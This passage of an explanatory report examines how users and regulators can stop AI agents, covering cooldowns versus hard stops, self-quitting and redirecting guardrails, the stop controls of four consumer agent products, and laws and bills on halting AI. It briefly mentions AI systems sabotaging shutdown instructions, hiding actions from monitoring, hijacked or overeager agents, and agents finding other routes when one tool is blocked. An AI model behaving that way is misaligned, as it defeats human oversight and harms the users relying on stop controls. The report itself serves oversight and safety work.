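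The outcome of the folder migration depends on the order of the steps. If the agent copies each file, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, an abrupt stop leaves at worst a duplicate or an incomplete copy beside an intact original. Copying all 1,000 files before deleting anything is safer still, because a single approval gate before the deletions then protects every original, though it requires some extra disk space.

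Finishing one file is not enough if the files depend on each other. For example, a photo library may work only when its database of picture locations matches the folder. The smallest safe unit is then all 1,000 files. The user can let the agent finish or have the 600 files moved back (a compensating action), but either option means trusting the agent or doing the work by hand. If the new folder turns out to be public, the agent should stop at once, because breaking the library does less harm than exposing the photos.

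Suppose the agent makes one mistake a minute for eight hours, as in the earlier overnight example, and a detector halts it after every 20 mistakes.

| Response to the alarm | Mistakes by morning |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| A one-hour cooldown each time | 120 |
| A one-hour cooldown, then a hard stop at the second alarm | 40 |
| A hard stop at the first alarm | 20 |

With repeated cooldowns, the agent works for 20 minutes and rests for 60, so it completes six cycles in eight hours. But if the first alarm was false, a hard stop loses the user most of a night's useful work, while a cooldown loses an hour. Cooldowns slow the agent until an absent user can decide whether the alarm was right, which suits an agent whose mistakes the user can reverse. For an agent that makes payments, even 20 mistakes are too many, so the first alarm should trigger a hard stop.

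A cooldown lets the agent continue if the user doesn't answer an alarm, even if the user is asleep. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule with the opposite default. For the company's most severe monitoring alerts, the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Railways applied the same principle when crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosives that went off under the wheels. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, drivers had to treat the absence of any signal after the explosion as a danger signal.

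### Trading halts and kill functions

Financial markets use both timed halts and hard stops. After violent price swings on 6 May 2010, US exchanges began pausing trading in individual stocks during extraordinary volatility. In April 2011 they proposed a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

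The system sets a price band around a stock's recent average price. In an example on the LULD Plan's website, a stock that closed at $25.00 has limits of $23.75 and $26.25. The stock enters a "limit state" when the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one. If traders do not execute or cancel all the quotations at the limit within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

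Market-wide trading halts last longer after larger price falls. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% thresholds can each trigger a halt only once a day. The night-time agent that gets one cooldown and then a hard stop follows the same pattern.

Article 12 of the EU regulation RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The UK has kept this rule in its own law as part of *Resilience of Trading Systems*. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. A record like this would answer part of Parnes's objection, because the firm could stop one algorithm without guessing which one.

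ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains that the rule requires firms to be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. Firms do not need a single button for all their systems, and they may use gradual procedures to avoid disorder in the market.

Timed halts and kill functions suit different faults. A timed halt is for markets where many participants are reacting to each other, and it probably helps because it gives them time to look for news and change their orders. During an agent's cooldown, nothing changes unless a person or an outside service changes it. ESMA considers the kill function essential for risks such as an algorithm that does not behave as expected, which is closer to the problem of a misbehaving agent. Even in markets, timed halts can recur. A commentary in Markets Media welcomed one amendment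 to the US plan because it should reduce repeated pauses in the same stock.

Hard stops and cooldowns don't replace each other. A regulation in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility, to be able to operate a kill function and to limit how many orders each member can send per second. An agent could similarly have a cap on its rate of actions, a cooldown for overloaded services and a hard stop for faults. But the kill function can withdraw an unexecuted order because the exchange accepts cancellations, while an ordinary mail service can't withdraw a message it has delivered.

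### Agents that quit by themselves

An agent could also halt itself before a risky action, which would help when nobody is awake to stop it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models, counting one model's two modes separately. The models worked through 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, e-mail and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important.

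Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second told the model that it could quit at any time. The third told it that it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

In one task, the agent had to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. In the examples Bonagiri and colleagues give, the agent with no quit option used the first address. The agent with the optional quit recognised the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The agent with the strict instruction quit and asked which address was right.

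Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the strict instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The optional version raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". The results differed widely between models:

| Model | Safety without quitting | Safety with strict instruction | Helpfulness without quitting | Helpfulness with strict instruction | Tasks quit under strict instruction |
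|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the results differed between proprietary and open-weight models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety but lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. GPT-4o had a much larger loss of helpfulness, at 0.31. The six open-weight models, all but one of which rarely quit, gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful.

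The scoring also favours quitting, because an agent that gives up before taking any risky action gets the full 3 points for safety. The tasks were all risky and ambiguous, and the simulator was set to make failure more likely, so the results provide little evidence of how often the same instruction would make an agent give up on ordinary email. The experiment also ran only in simulation, with models from 2025 or earlier.

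A user can easily add the quit instruction to a hard stop, but it cannot replace one, because the model decides whether to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that a better agent would choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

### Redirecting instead of stopping

Check Point argues that guiding an agent back to its task is usually better than stopping it. In its approach, software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. For example, if the inbox agent were about to delete a bank letter, the software could block the deletion and suggest labeling the letter "to read" instead.

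According to ETN, Check Point found that offering alternatives prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, while agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security controls. This result comes from the vendor's own research tests and doesn't show how well a commercial product performs.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some independent support. It describes a method that tracks how data moves through an agent and its harness and checks those movements against written policies. When an action violates a policy, the method gives the agent feedback that points it to a safe alternative. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence.

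The model still has to use the feedback well. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), when the guardrail flags an action, the agent can refuse the task or propose a different action, which the guardrail also checks. This second check matters because the new action may be no better than the first.

Redirecting works only for problems that the software recognises. If a learned rule makes the agent archive school messages, the software may treat each archiving action as part of the agent's normal task and not correct it. Redirecting also leaves the agent running while the user looks for the cause.

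Check Point treats the kill switch as a last resort, and wants an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has taken control of an agent. It would redirect agents that pursue their task too eagerly, which it considers far more common than hijacked ones. But a user who sees 20 strange messages on a phone usually cannot tell which kind of agent sent them, and stopping an overeager agent does less harm than leaving a hijacked one running.

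## What consumer agents let their users stop

Khan tested toolkits for developers, so the results don't establish how finished products behave. The closest evidence for those products is the instructions that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the OpenClaw project publish for their agents, which at least show what controls a user has.

Most of these help pages are undated and the makers rewrite them often, so the column headings give the months when the pages contained this information. "Not documented" means the makers' pages on tasks, schedules and stopping don't describe a feature, though the product may still have it.

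| | Gemini Spark (July and October 2026) | ChatGPT scheduled tasks (August and October 2026) | Claude Cowork (August and November 2026) | OpenClaw (February to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the current run | "Stop" in Spark's text box | Not documented | Not documented | "/stop", a stop phrase sent on its own, or a button in the web interface |
| In-flight actions after a stop | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented for a stop; after any other message, running tools finish by default |
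| Pause for schedules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not documented in the pages on stopping and queues |
| One control for everything | Turning Spark off | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented; "/stop" covers one session |
| Use from another device | A phone app exists, but the steps for turning Spark off cover only the web and Mac | The web, and supported phone apps for tasks that an event starts | Any device can open a cloud session and redirect it | A message from a connected chat app |
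| Cooldown | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| What restarts it | Turning Spark on resumes paused tasks and schedules automatically | The user resumes the task, or reviews the action it is waiting on | The user resumes the schedule | The next message starts a new run |
| What happens to memory | Tasks, threads and schedules survive turning Spark off; data on the remote browser and computer does not | Not documented | Not documented for a stop; the user can edit or delete it separately | Not documented for a stop |

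No maker documents a cooldown, although some ordinary limits can act like one by accident. Spark does not run a schedule if the user has reached the plan's usage limit when it is due. A faulty schedule could therefore stop running on a busy day and resume when the allowance renews, without anyone having checked it.

The row on in-flight actions matters more, because a user who presses "Stop" while a payment is on its way to the bank can't tell from these instructions whether the payment will arrive.

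### Two Stop buttons in Gemini Spark

Suppose the inbox agent runs in Spark and has opened a website in the user's Chrome browser to leave a mailing list. The user sees that it is the school's list. According to Google's main Spark page, as of 24 October 2026, the user can click "Stop" in the browser's side panel to end the browsing. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue the task. It may open the remote browser, use a different tool, or give up.

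A separate "Stop" button in Spark's text box cancels the whole task. The side panel's button has the same name but a narrower scope. A worried user will probably press the one in the side panel because it is nearest to what they are watching, and the agent could still leave the school's list by another route.

The user can also take control of the browser, do some steps manually and then return control to Gemini. This pauses Gemini's use of the browser, but Google does not explain whether the task's other tools also wait.

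Approval gates should make this situation rarer. Google designed Spark to ask before it sends communications, modifies data, makes purchases or submits web forms, so leaving the list through a form should need the user's approval. Google also warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection and calls the user's supervision the most important safeguard. If Spark has already changed something in Gmail or Google Calendar, the user has to reverse the change by hand, using a link in Spark's confirmation.

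### Turning Spark off and on again

Turning Spark off is the only control in the table that covers a whole agent. It pauses every task and schedule and deletes the remote browser's saved data. That data includes the cookies that keep the agent signed in to websites, so the agent also loses some of its access.

Turning Spark off only pauses its tasks and schedules, and Gemini automatically resumes them when the user turns Spark back on. If a user turns Spark off on Wednesday to stop a bad clean-up, then turns it on again on Friday to book a restaurant, the clean-up resumes too.

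A user could pause the faulty schedule separately before turning Spark back on, but it's unclear whether it would stay paused, because Google does not distinguish schedules that the user paused from those that the switch paused. Deleting the schedule removes this uncertainty, but the user would have to write it again later. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, as of 26 July 2026, deleting a task's thread also deletes every schedule in that thread.

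The same page gives a limit of 50 active schedules and describes pausing them one by one. If each took ten seconds, pausing all 50 would take more than eight minutes, so someone who doesn't know which schedule is at fault has good reason to turn Spark off first. Cancelling the subscription is a poor substitute because it pauses the schedules but lets tasks already in progress finish.

Google also warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action. This can extend the window of harm, because the user can't reach the control until they are back online. If the agent starts a wrong clean-up at 7:00, just as its user begins a three-hour flight without a connection, the user can't stop it until 10:00. Some actions may wait for confirmation, and Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

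Users cannot easily plan to be online at the right moment either, because Google describes run times as approximate and a schedule can also start when a particular kind of e-mail arrives.

Switching off the computer may not stop Spark. Google states in its notes on turning Spark off that schedules will not run if the user's device is off, yet a task in the remote browser can continue without the device. Google does not explain how the two fit together, so users should probably assume that Spark could keep working while their device is off.

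Spark is available on phones, where a user away from home would most need to turn it off, but Google's instructions for doing so cover only the web app on a computer and the Mac app. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records that, since 14 July, users have been able to have the Gemini app act on their Mac from another device. Google therefore documents how to start an agent remotely more fully than how to stop one remotely.

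### ChatGPT's controls for the next run

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, updated around the middle of August 2026, opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs readers to its successor, ChatGPT Work. The old instructions remain below the notice and are easy to mistake for current ones. They say users can interrupt the agent in the middle of a task, and advise them to stop a task immediately if anything looks suspicious. These instructions are weak evidence about ChatGPT Work because OpenAI wrote them for the withdrawn agent.

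Work can run tasks on a schedule or in response to a new e-mail, a Slack message or activity on GitHub. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, updated around the end of October 2026, explains how to pause, resume, edit or delete these tasks from a page called Scheduled. A user can pause a task to prevent later runs, but the document gives no way to end a run that has already started and doesn't explain whether pausing affects it.

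An action that sends a message or changes data outside ChatGPT may require approval, and the task pauses until the user reviews the action. OpenAI mentions no time limit, so a request could still be waiting days later.

OpenAI also lets events start tasks at most 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across all of a user's tasks. The daily limit adds nothing, because 30 runs an hour for 24 hours is 720. Both limits count runs rather than the actions within them, so a faulty task that archived 40 messages per run could archive 1,200 in an hour without exceeding either limit.

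Plus subscribers can have up to five active tasks and Pro subscribers up to fifteen, few enough to check by hand. The list is worth checking even for users who have never scheduled anything, because connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly task. Scheduled tasks can also run in the background without posting updates, so a task may still be running even if the chat shows no new messages.

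Deleting a conversation in ChatGPT pauses the associated task, which the user can resume later, but in Spark it deletes the schedules. Someone who uses both products could reasonably expect the wrong result.

Where a task runs also affects how a user can stop it. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, as of 29 August 2026, tells users to keep the computer on and the desktop app running if a task needs files or skills stored only on that computer. Other tasks can run in the cloud and continue after the laptop is closed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate automations, so a user who wants to stop everything has to check more than one list.

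A paused task may also keep what it has learned. OpenAI says tasks that monitor something for changes can use information from previous runs. A mistake in one of those runs about which messages matter could therefore carry over into the first run after the pause. OpenAI does not document a way to clear this information without deleting the task.

### Claude Cowork after the laptop closes

Claude Cowork shows how quickly such instructions can go out of date. In February 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's notice that scheduled tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. A task that missed its time ran when the computer woke up, so closing the laptop delayed the 7:00 clean-up until someone opened the computer again.

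By 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* described tasks that run remotely on time even if the computer is asleep. On individual plans, tasks that users had created on their own computers move to the cloud automatically. Closing the laptop lid therefore no longer stopped the agent, as it had in February, even if the user had not changed a setting. Tasks tied to a folder on the computer still need the computer awake.

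Dispatch carries out its tasks on the user's desktop, so the computer must be awake and the app open. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as of 24 November, ordinary sessions that users started on their own computers before 6 October may end if the app closes, while those in the cloud continue.

Anthropic describes several ways to intervene in a run in progress, but no stop button. The user can open the session on any device and redirect the work, which depends on Claude reading and following the message. The user can also delete the task at any time. Anthropic says the task's data then disappears from the history at once and from its servers within 30 days, but does not document whether deletion stops a task that is still running.

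The mode selector is the closest thing to a stop or pause control, and users can change it at any time. It determines what happens when Claude tries to use a connector, the link to an outside service such as a mailbox.

- In Manual mode, Claude asks before using any tool that the user has set to "Needs approval".
- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most of these actions and Claude asks only about some of them.
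- In Skip mode, they run with no check at all.

If the inbox agent's user switches to Manual at 7:04, the agent should wait for the user's answer before archiving each further message, but only if the archiving tool is set to "Needs approval". If the tool is set to "Always allow", the agent keeps archiving without asking, even in Manual mode. Manual mode is therefore an approval gate on part of the agent's work, not really a stop.

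A user can also set a single tool to "Blocked", which denies it in all three modes. Anthropic does not document whether a new setting affects a run already under way. It does warn that another setting, "Always ask", covers only the chosen tool, and that Claude may be able to get the same information with a different one. Spark's browser button has the same weakness, because the model can look for another route when one is closed.

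In auto mode, Claude automatically goes back to asking permission for each step if the check keeps blocking its actions. Anthropic doesn't say how many blocks this takes, and acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. The check would do little to protect the school messages, since archiving one looks harmless.

Anthropic is more candid about Dispatch than about Cowork in general. As of 23 August 2026, it told users that before enabling Dispatch, they should make sure they know how to quickly disconnect or revoke access. The instructions for Dispatch do not give the steps. Dispatch also reports the outcome of a task without showing every action along the way, which is convenient but makes users less likely to notice a mistake while the task is running.

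Cowork users can run a single task without memory, but they must choose this before sending the first message and cannot change it later, so the setting doesn't help once a task has gone wrong. If a user has attached instructions to a folder, Claude can update them on its own during a session. After a stop, a bad rule could therefore be in those instructions or in the memory list.

### OpenClaw's stop phrases

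OpenClaw is the only one of the four whose code is public. The code shows that at the start of 2026 it recognised only the command "/stop" and six words as a stop: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the change that lengthened the list, shows that the software had removed spaces at either end, ignored capitals and compared what was left with the six words, so "STOP" would have matched but "stop!" would not.

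The change added fourteen stop phrases, including "stop don't do anything", which Yue typed at 6:02 p.m. Its tests still rejected "do not do that", but that had also become a stop phrase by the time of the release (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's orders would have ended the run under the new version, which came out on 25 February 2026 at 02:59 UTC (OpenClaw, 2026), two days after Willison posted her account.

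OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives the list as of 26 October 2026. It includes "halt" and common phrases in several other languages. "Wait", one of the original six, is no longer listed. It may still work and just be missing from the documentation, but users can't count on it.

The agent aborts only if the stop phrase is the entire message, so "stop" works, but "stop, that's the bank" goes to the model as an ordinary message. This rule keeps the agent from halting at a request like "stop by the pharmacy's website". However, people in a hurry tend to explain what is wrong, so they are the most likely to send a message that doesn't trigger the stop.

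When the software does recognise "/stop", it ends the current run, clears messages queued for that session and stops any helper agents the run had started, according to the instructions from February. The reply gives the number of helpers stopped.

OpenClaw tells users to end a background process, like either of the two scripts that Ash left running, by asking the agent to run a "kill" command with the process's identifier. To finish stopping the agent, the user therefore has to start it again and trust it to carry out the request. Someone at the computer could end the process directly, as Yue did, but a person with only a phone could not.

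### Messages that steer a run

A message that doesn't match a stop phrase goes into a queue, and what happens next depends on a setting with four values. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes them as of 12 October 2026:

- "Steer", the default, passes the message to the model during the current run.
- "Followup" holds it until the run has ended.
- "Collect" does the same but combines several waiting messages where it can.
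- "Interrupt" aborts the run and starts a new one with the latest message.

With "steer", the model receives the user's message only when the harness next asks it for a reply. Suppose the model has requested forty archive actions, and the user types "not the bank letters!" just after the third has started. In the 8 July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness carried out the whole batch before passing on the message, so all forty actions would run. By October, the harness could skip actions that had not yet started if it was running the batch one action at a time. The third action would finish, and the remaining 37 would not run. If the harness runs the forty actions in parallel, it still completes them all.

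This is an improvement, but what the agent does next still depends on the model. After reading the message, it may leave the bank letters alone and carry on with the newsletters, which might be what the user wanted, or it may misinterpret the message. Steering corrects an agent that is working properly, but a user who no longer trusts the agent needs a stop phrase.

"Followup" is the worst setting for an emergency because it holds a warning until the run is over, and a run can last up to 48 hours by default.

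The "interrupt" setting comes closest to what people expect when they object to something. With it, Yue's first question, "What's going on?", would have ended the run at 6:00. But every harmless remark ends the run too. "Interrupt" also isn't a hard stop, because a new run starts immediately and could resume the old job. Users can choose the setting separately for each chat app, so one compromise is to use "interrupt" in the app on their phone and "steer" in the one at their desk.

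When a user stops a session, OpenClaw sensibly cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the active run. If it aborted the run first, the next message in the queue could start another. In a shared session, a stop covers only the work that the person asking has the authority to cancel.

If someone shuts OpenClaw down completely, queued messages typed into its own apps come back marked as interrupted, and the user has to send them again. If the computer merely goes to sleep, the queue continues when it wakes. Closing the lid of a laptop that hosts OpenClaw therefore pauses it until someone opens it, even for an unrelated reason.

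A run that OpenClaw has accepted can also continue after the user's app disconnects. If the user loses or withdraws a permission in the meantime, that change still applies to the run's later actions.

OpenClaw can also abort a run by itself when it detects no progress. If the user is waiting for an answer, it then tries once to continue the request and instructs the model not to repeat completed actions. That instruction is only text, so it doesn't protect against double execution the way a gate at the commit point would. Retrying is sensible when a run has frozen, but it means OpenClaw may keep working on a request after an automatic abort, so a user who sees that a run has ended has reason to check who ended it.

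### Kill switches sold to organisations

Companies can buy stop controls that are mostly unavailable to consumers, but the vendors' own descriptions show that these controls are also partial. Okta sells software that manages which people and programs can sign in to a company's systems. As of 23 June 2026, its kill switch for AI agents was a manual procedure in which an administrator disabled the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the server that issued its access tokens.

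After all three steps the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator takes a fourth step and revokes them. If a token lasts an hour (an illustrative figure, since Okta gives none) and the agent makes one wrong change a minute, it could make up to 60 more.

Okta's switch doesn't trigger automatically, though Okta lists automatic triggers as a future feature. It advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. ServiceNow's detector is automatic but takes days by default. CrowdStrike's switch ends the agent and cuts its network access, while Okta's acts only on the agent's credentials. A company that bought both switches would still need someone to check the agent's schedules and any work that other services had already accepted.

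### What the makers document of a hard stop

Judged against the seven requirements for a hard stop, the documentation for these products has a good deal of information on preventing the next run but little on stopping the current one.

OpenClaw most clearly enforces stops outside the model, using ordinary code to compare a message with the list of stop phrases. Google says a button cancels a task but doesn't explain what the button acts on. Turning Spark off and pausing a schedule presumably work regardless of what the model does, though Google doesn't say so.

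None of the four makers documents a check for the stop at each commit point. That check would determine whether the message being sent at 7:04 goes out. OpenClaw comes closest by documenting which tool calls finish after a steering message, but a stop could behave differently.

OpenClaw's "/stop" also stops helper agents. Cowork can have several helpers working in parallel, but Anthropic doesn't document how a user would halt them together. Spark has the broadest control over work that is waiting to run, since turning it off pauses all its schedules at once, but its automatic resumption undoes much of the benefit.

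All four makers let users restrict the agent's access in some way, for example by blocking a connector in Cowork. A user who doubts that a stop has worked can restrict access without waiting to find out. It's less certain that the restriction takes effect during a run, although OpenClaw does document that withdrawing a permission applies to later actions.

Consumer agents differ in what they do when in doubt. ChatGPT's tasks wait if an action needs approval. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait or may finish without that tool. If a user answers a question from an OpenClaw agent and the confirmation gets lost, the software reports that the outcome is uncertain and does not resend the answer.

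No maker describes a report that lists which actions took effect, which ones the stop prevented and which have an unknown outcome. Spark has the most useful substitute, a panel showing a task's completed, current and planned steps along with the files it read or changed. ChatGPT keeps a history of runs. Either would help a user work out what happened, but neither maker promises to mark an action interrupted halfway as "outcome unknown".

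Even complete instructions describe only what the maker intends, and Khan's results show how far that can be from what the software does. Users can run a rough, harmless test by asking the agent to create forty numbered notes, one at a time, pressing the documented stop at about the tenth, and counting the notes five minutes later. Doing this once from the phone and once with the laptop closed would settle questions the help pages don't answer, at least until the next update.

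## What laws and official guidance require

The makers of consumer agents do not document much of how stopping works, and hardly any law requires them to document more. Several governments have written rules on stopping AI, but most give the power to stop it to a regulator, a developer or a company's staff, and few give it to the person using the agent.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that the people assigned to oversee a system can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. These overseers work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In a hospital, for example, a trained member of staff would be able to use the button, but the patient would not.

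A stop phrase like OpenClaw's might count as a "similar procedure". The Act doesn't define a safe state. *The Law of Stop*, by law professor Oren Perez, points out that whether an agent is in a safe state depends on which part someone stopped and what they preserved.

The rule covers only high-risk systems because the Act reserves its strictest product requirements for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as medical devices, or AI for listed uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A general personal agent would probably not count as high-risk, because tidying a private inbox is not on the list.

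Whether the agent counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. If a shop owner used the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would be on the high-risk list. The owner might also take on the provider's duties by giving the agent a high-risk purpose that its maker had not intended.

Article 26(5) also requires a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. No public authority can use the stop function built in under Article 14.

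These requirements also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act separately lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, which could take the model away from every agent that uses it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

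### Forty instruments and the stops they leave out

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Perez found binding stopping requirements in seven of them: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

Only three of the seven provide a way to halt a system in operation. Besides the EU AI Act, these are:

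- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, under which the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, which requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

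An agent that archives school messages would be unlikely to meet either threshold. The other four instruments apply to a service or its use. California's, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a business's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the business has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The figure of seven depends on how Perez counts. Korea's newer AI act gives nobody a specific power to halt a running system, but he includes it because an order to end a violation may force an operator to stop providing its system. He leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, and does not claim to cover every jurisdiction.

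More importantly for a user, the survey excludes measures that stop a service for only one person. That makes sense in a study of how to halt dangerous systems, but an agent's user needs a stop that applies only to them. Article 19 of China's measures on human-like interactive AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit. Of the provisions Perez discusses, this comes closest to a stop for ordinary users. But it probably doesn't cover an agent that only sorts mail, and ending a conversation doesn't necessarily cancel scheduled tasks.

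Twelve American states have passed thirteen statutes on companion chatbots. Three of those states forbid operators to make statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break, but none of the statutes requires the operator to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have required operators to block a chatbot's replies after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

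Perez also objects that the laws treat an agent as if it had a single off switch. He lists six places where someone could halt it: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once. With a self-hosted agent, the server running the program is the user's own computer. Yue ran to hers to stop the agent, and the law did not affect whether she could.

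### Bills in the US Congress

In the United States, no AI-specific law or executive order that Perez examined gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 doesn't mention halting one either. Members of Congress have proposed several bills, which differ in whom they cover.

| Bill | Whom it concerns | Who could order or carry out a stop | Latest status |
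|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful commercial models | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, and the developer carries it out | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to a House subcommittee |
| Frontier Act | Developers of advanced models | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations with agents on their networks | The organisation cuts off an agent's access | Announced in September 2026; reports differ on whether its sponsors have formally introduced it |

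The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, restrict access to it, reduce its computing power or shut it down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The bill might therefore cover Google or OpenAI because of their models, but it probably would not cover a project that only makes a harness.

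The government could issue an order if, for example, an AI system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring. It could also issue one if a system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger, so they might disable one capability before shutting down a whole model. The developer would have to preserve the model and its records and, where possible, tell affected users.

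Perez calls this the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming, so it doesn't settle who decides when the danger is over. It also gives an agent's user no way to request a stop.

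Even without such a law, federal officials have already caused a company to withdraw two models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped working for nearly three weeks unless its harness could switch to another model.

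The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards and guidelines for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling deployed agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of the Act's two sponsors, wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access "the second something looks wrong", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

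Gottheimer's remark concerns agents on an organisation's network, including ones that employees started themselves. If an employee connected a personal inbox agent to a work account, these standards could help the employer stop it, but they would not necessarily give the employee a better stop button.

*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 September that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing the bill. On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills announced but not formally introduced. On 21 September, IANS described it as introduced. The accounts may differ only because of their dates, since the House was sitting in the week of 14 September. WLRN expected no substantive action soon, because the House would then be away until after the November elections.

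### The Singapore Consensus

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed official guidance on who should do what. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries included Summer Yue of Meta. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so it is not binding.

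A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The eighth, interruptibility, means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. This asks for more than Article 14(4)(e), which doesn't mention reversing an action. (A neighbouring clause of the Act does let overseers reverse a system's output.)

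The principle divides the work among three parties:

- Agent developers build the stop. It has to operate outside the agent's reasoning and allow responses of increasing severity, from slowing the agent down to ending it completely.
- Deployers set the thresholds for stepping in, according to how much risk they can accept and how serious the fault is.
- Whoever controls the execution environment, where the agent runs, has to reverse the agent's effects on that environment when necessary, as well as halting it. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

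This division works well for a company but less well for a home user. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop controls the execution environment and is arguably also the deployer, so two of the three jobs fall to one person, who may not know how to do either. When the agent runs in a remote browser, the maker controls the environment and would have to help reverse what the agent did there.

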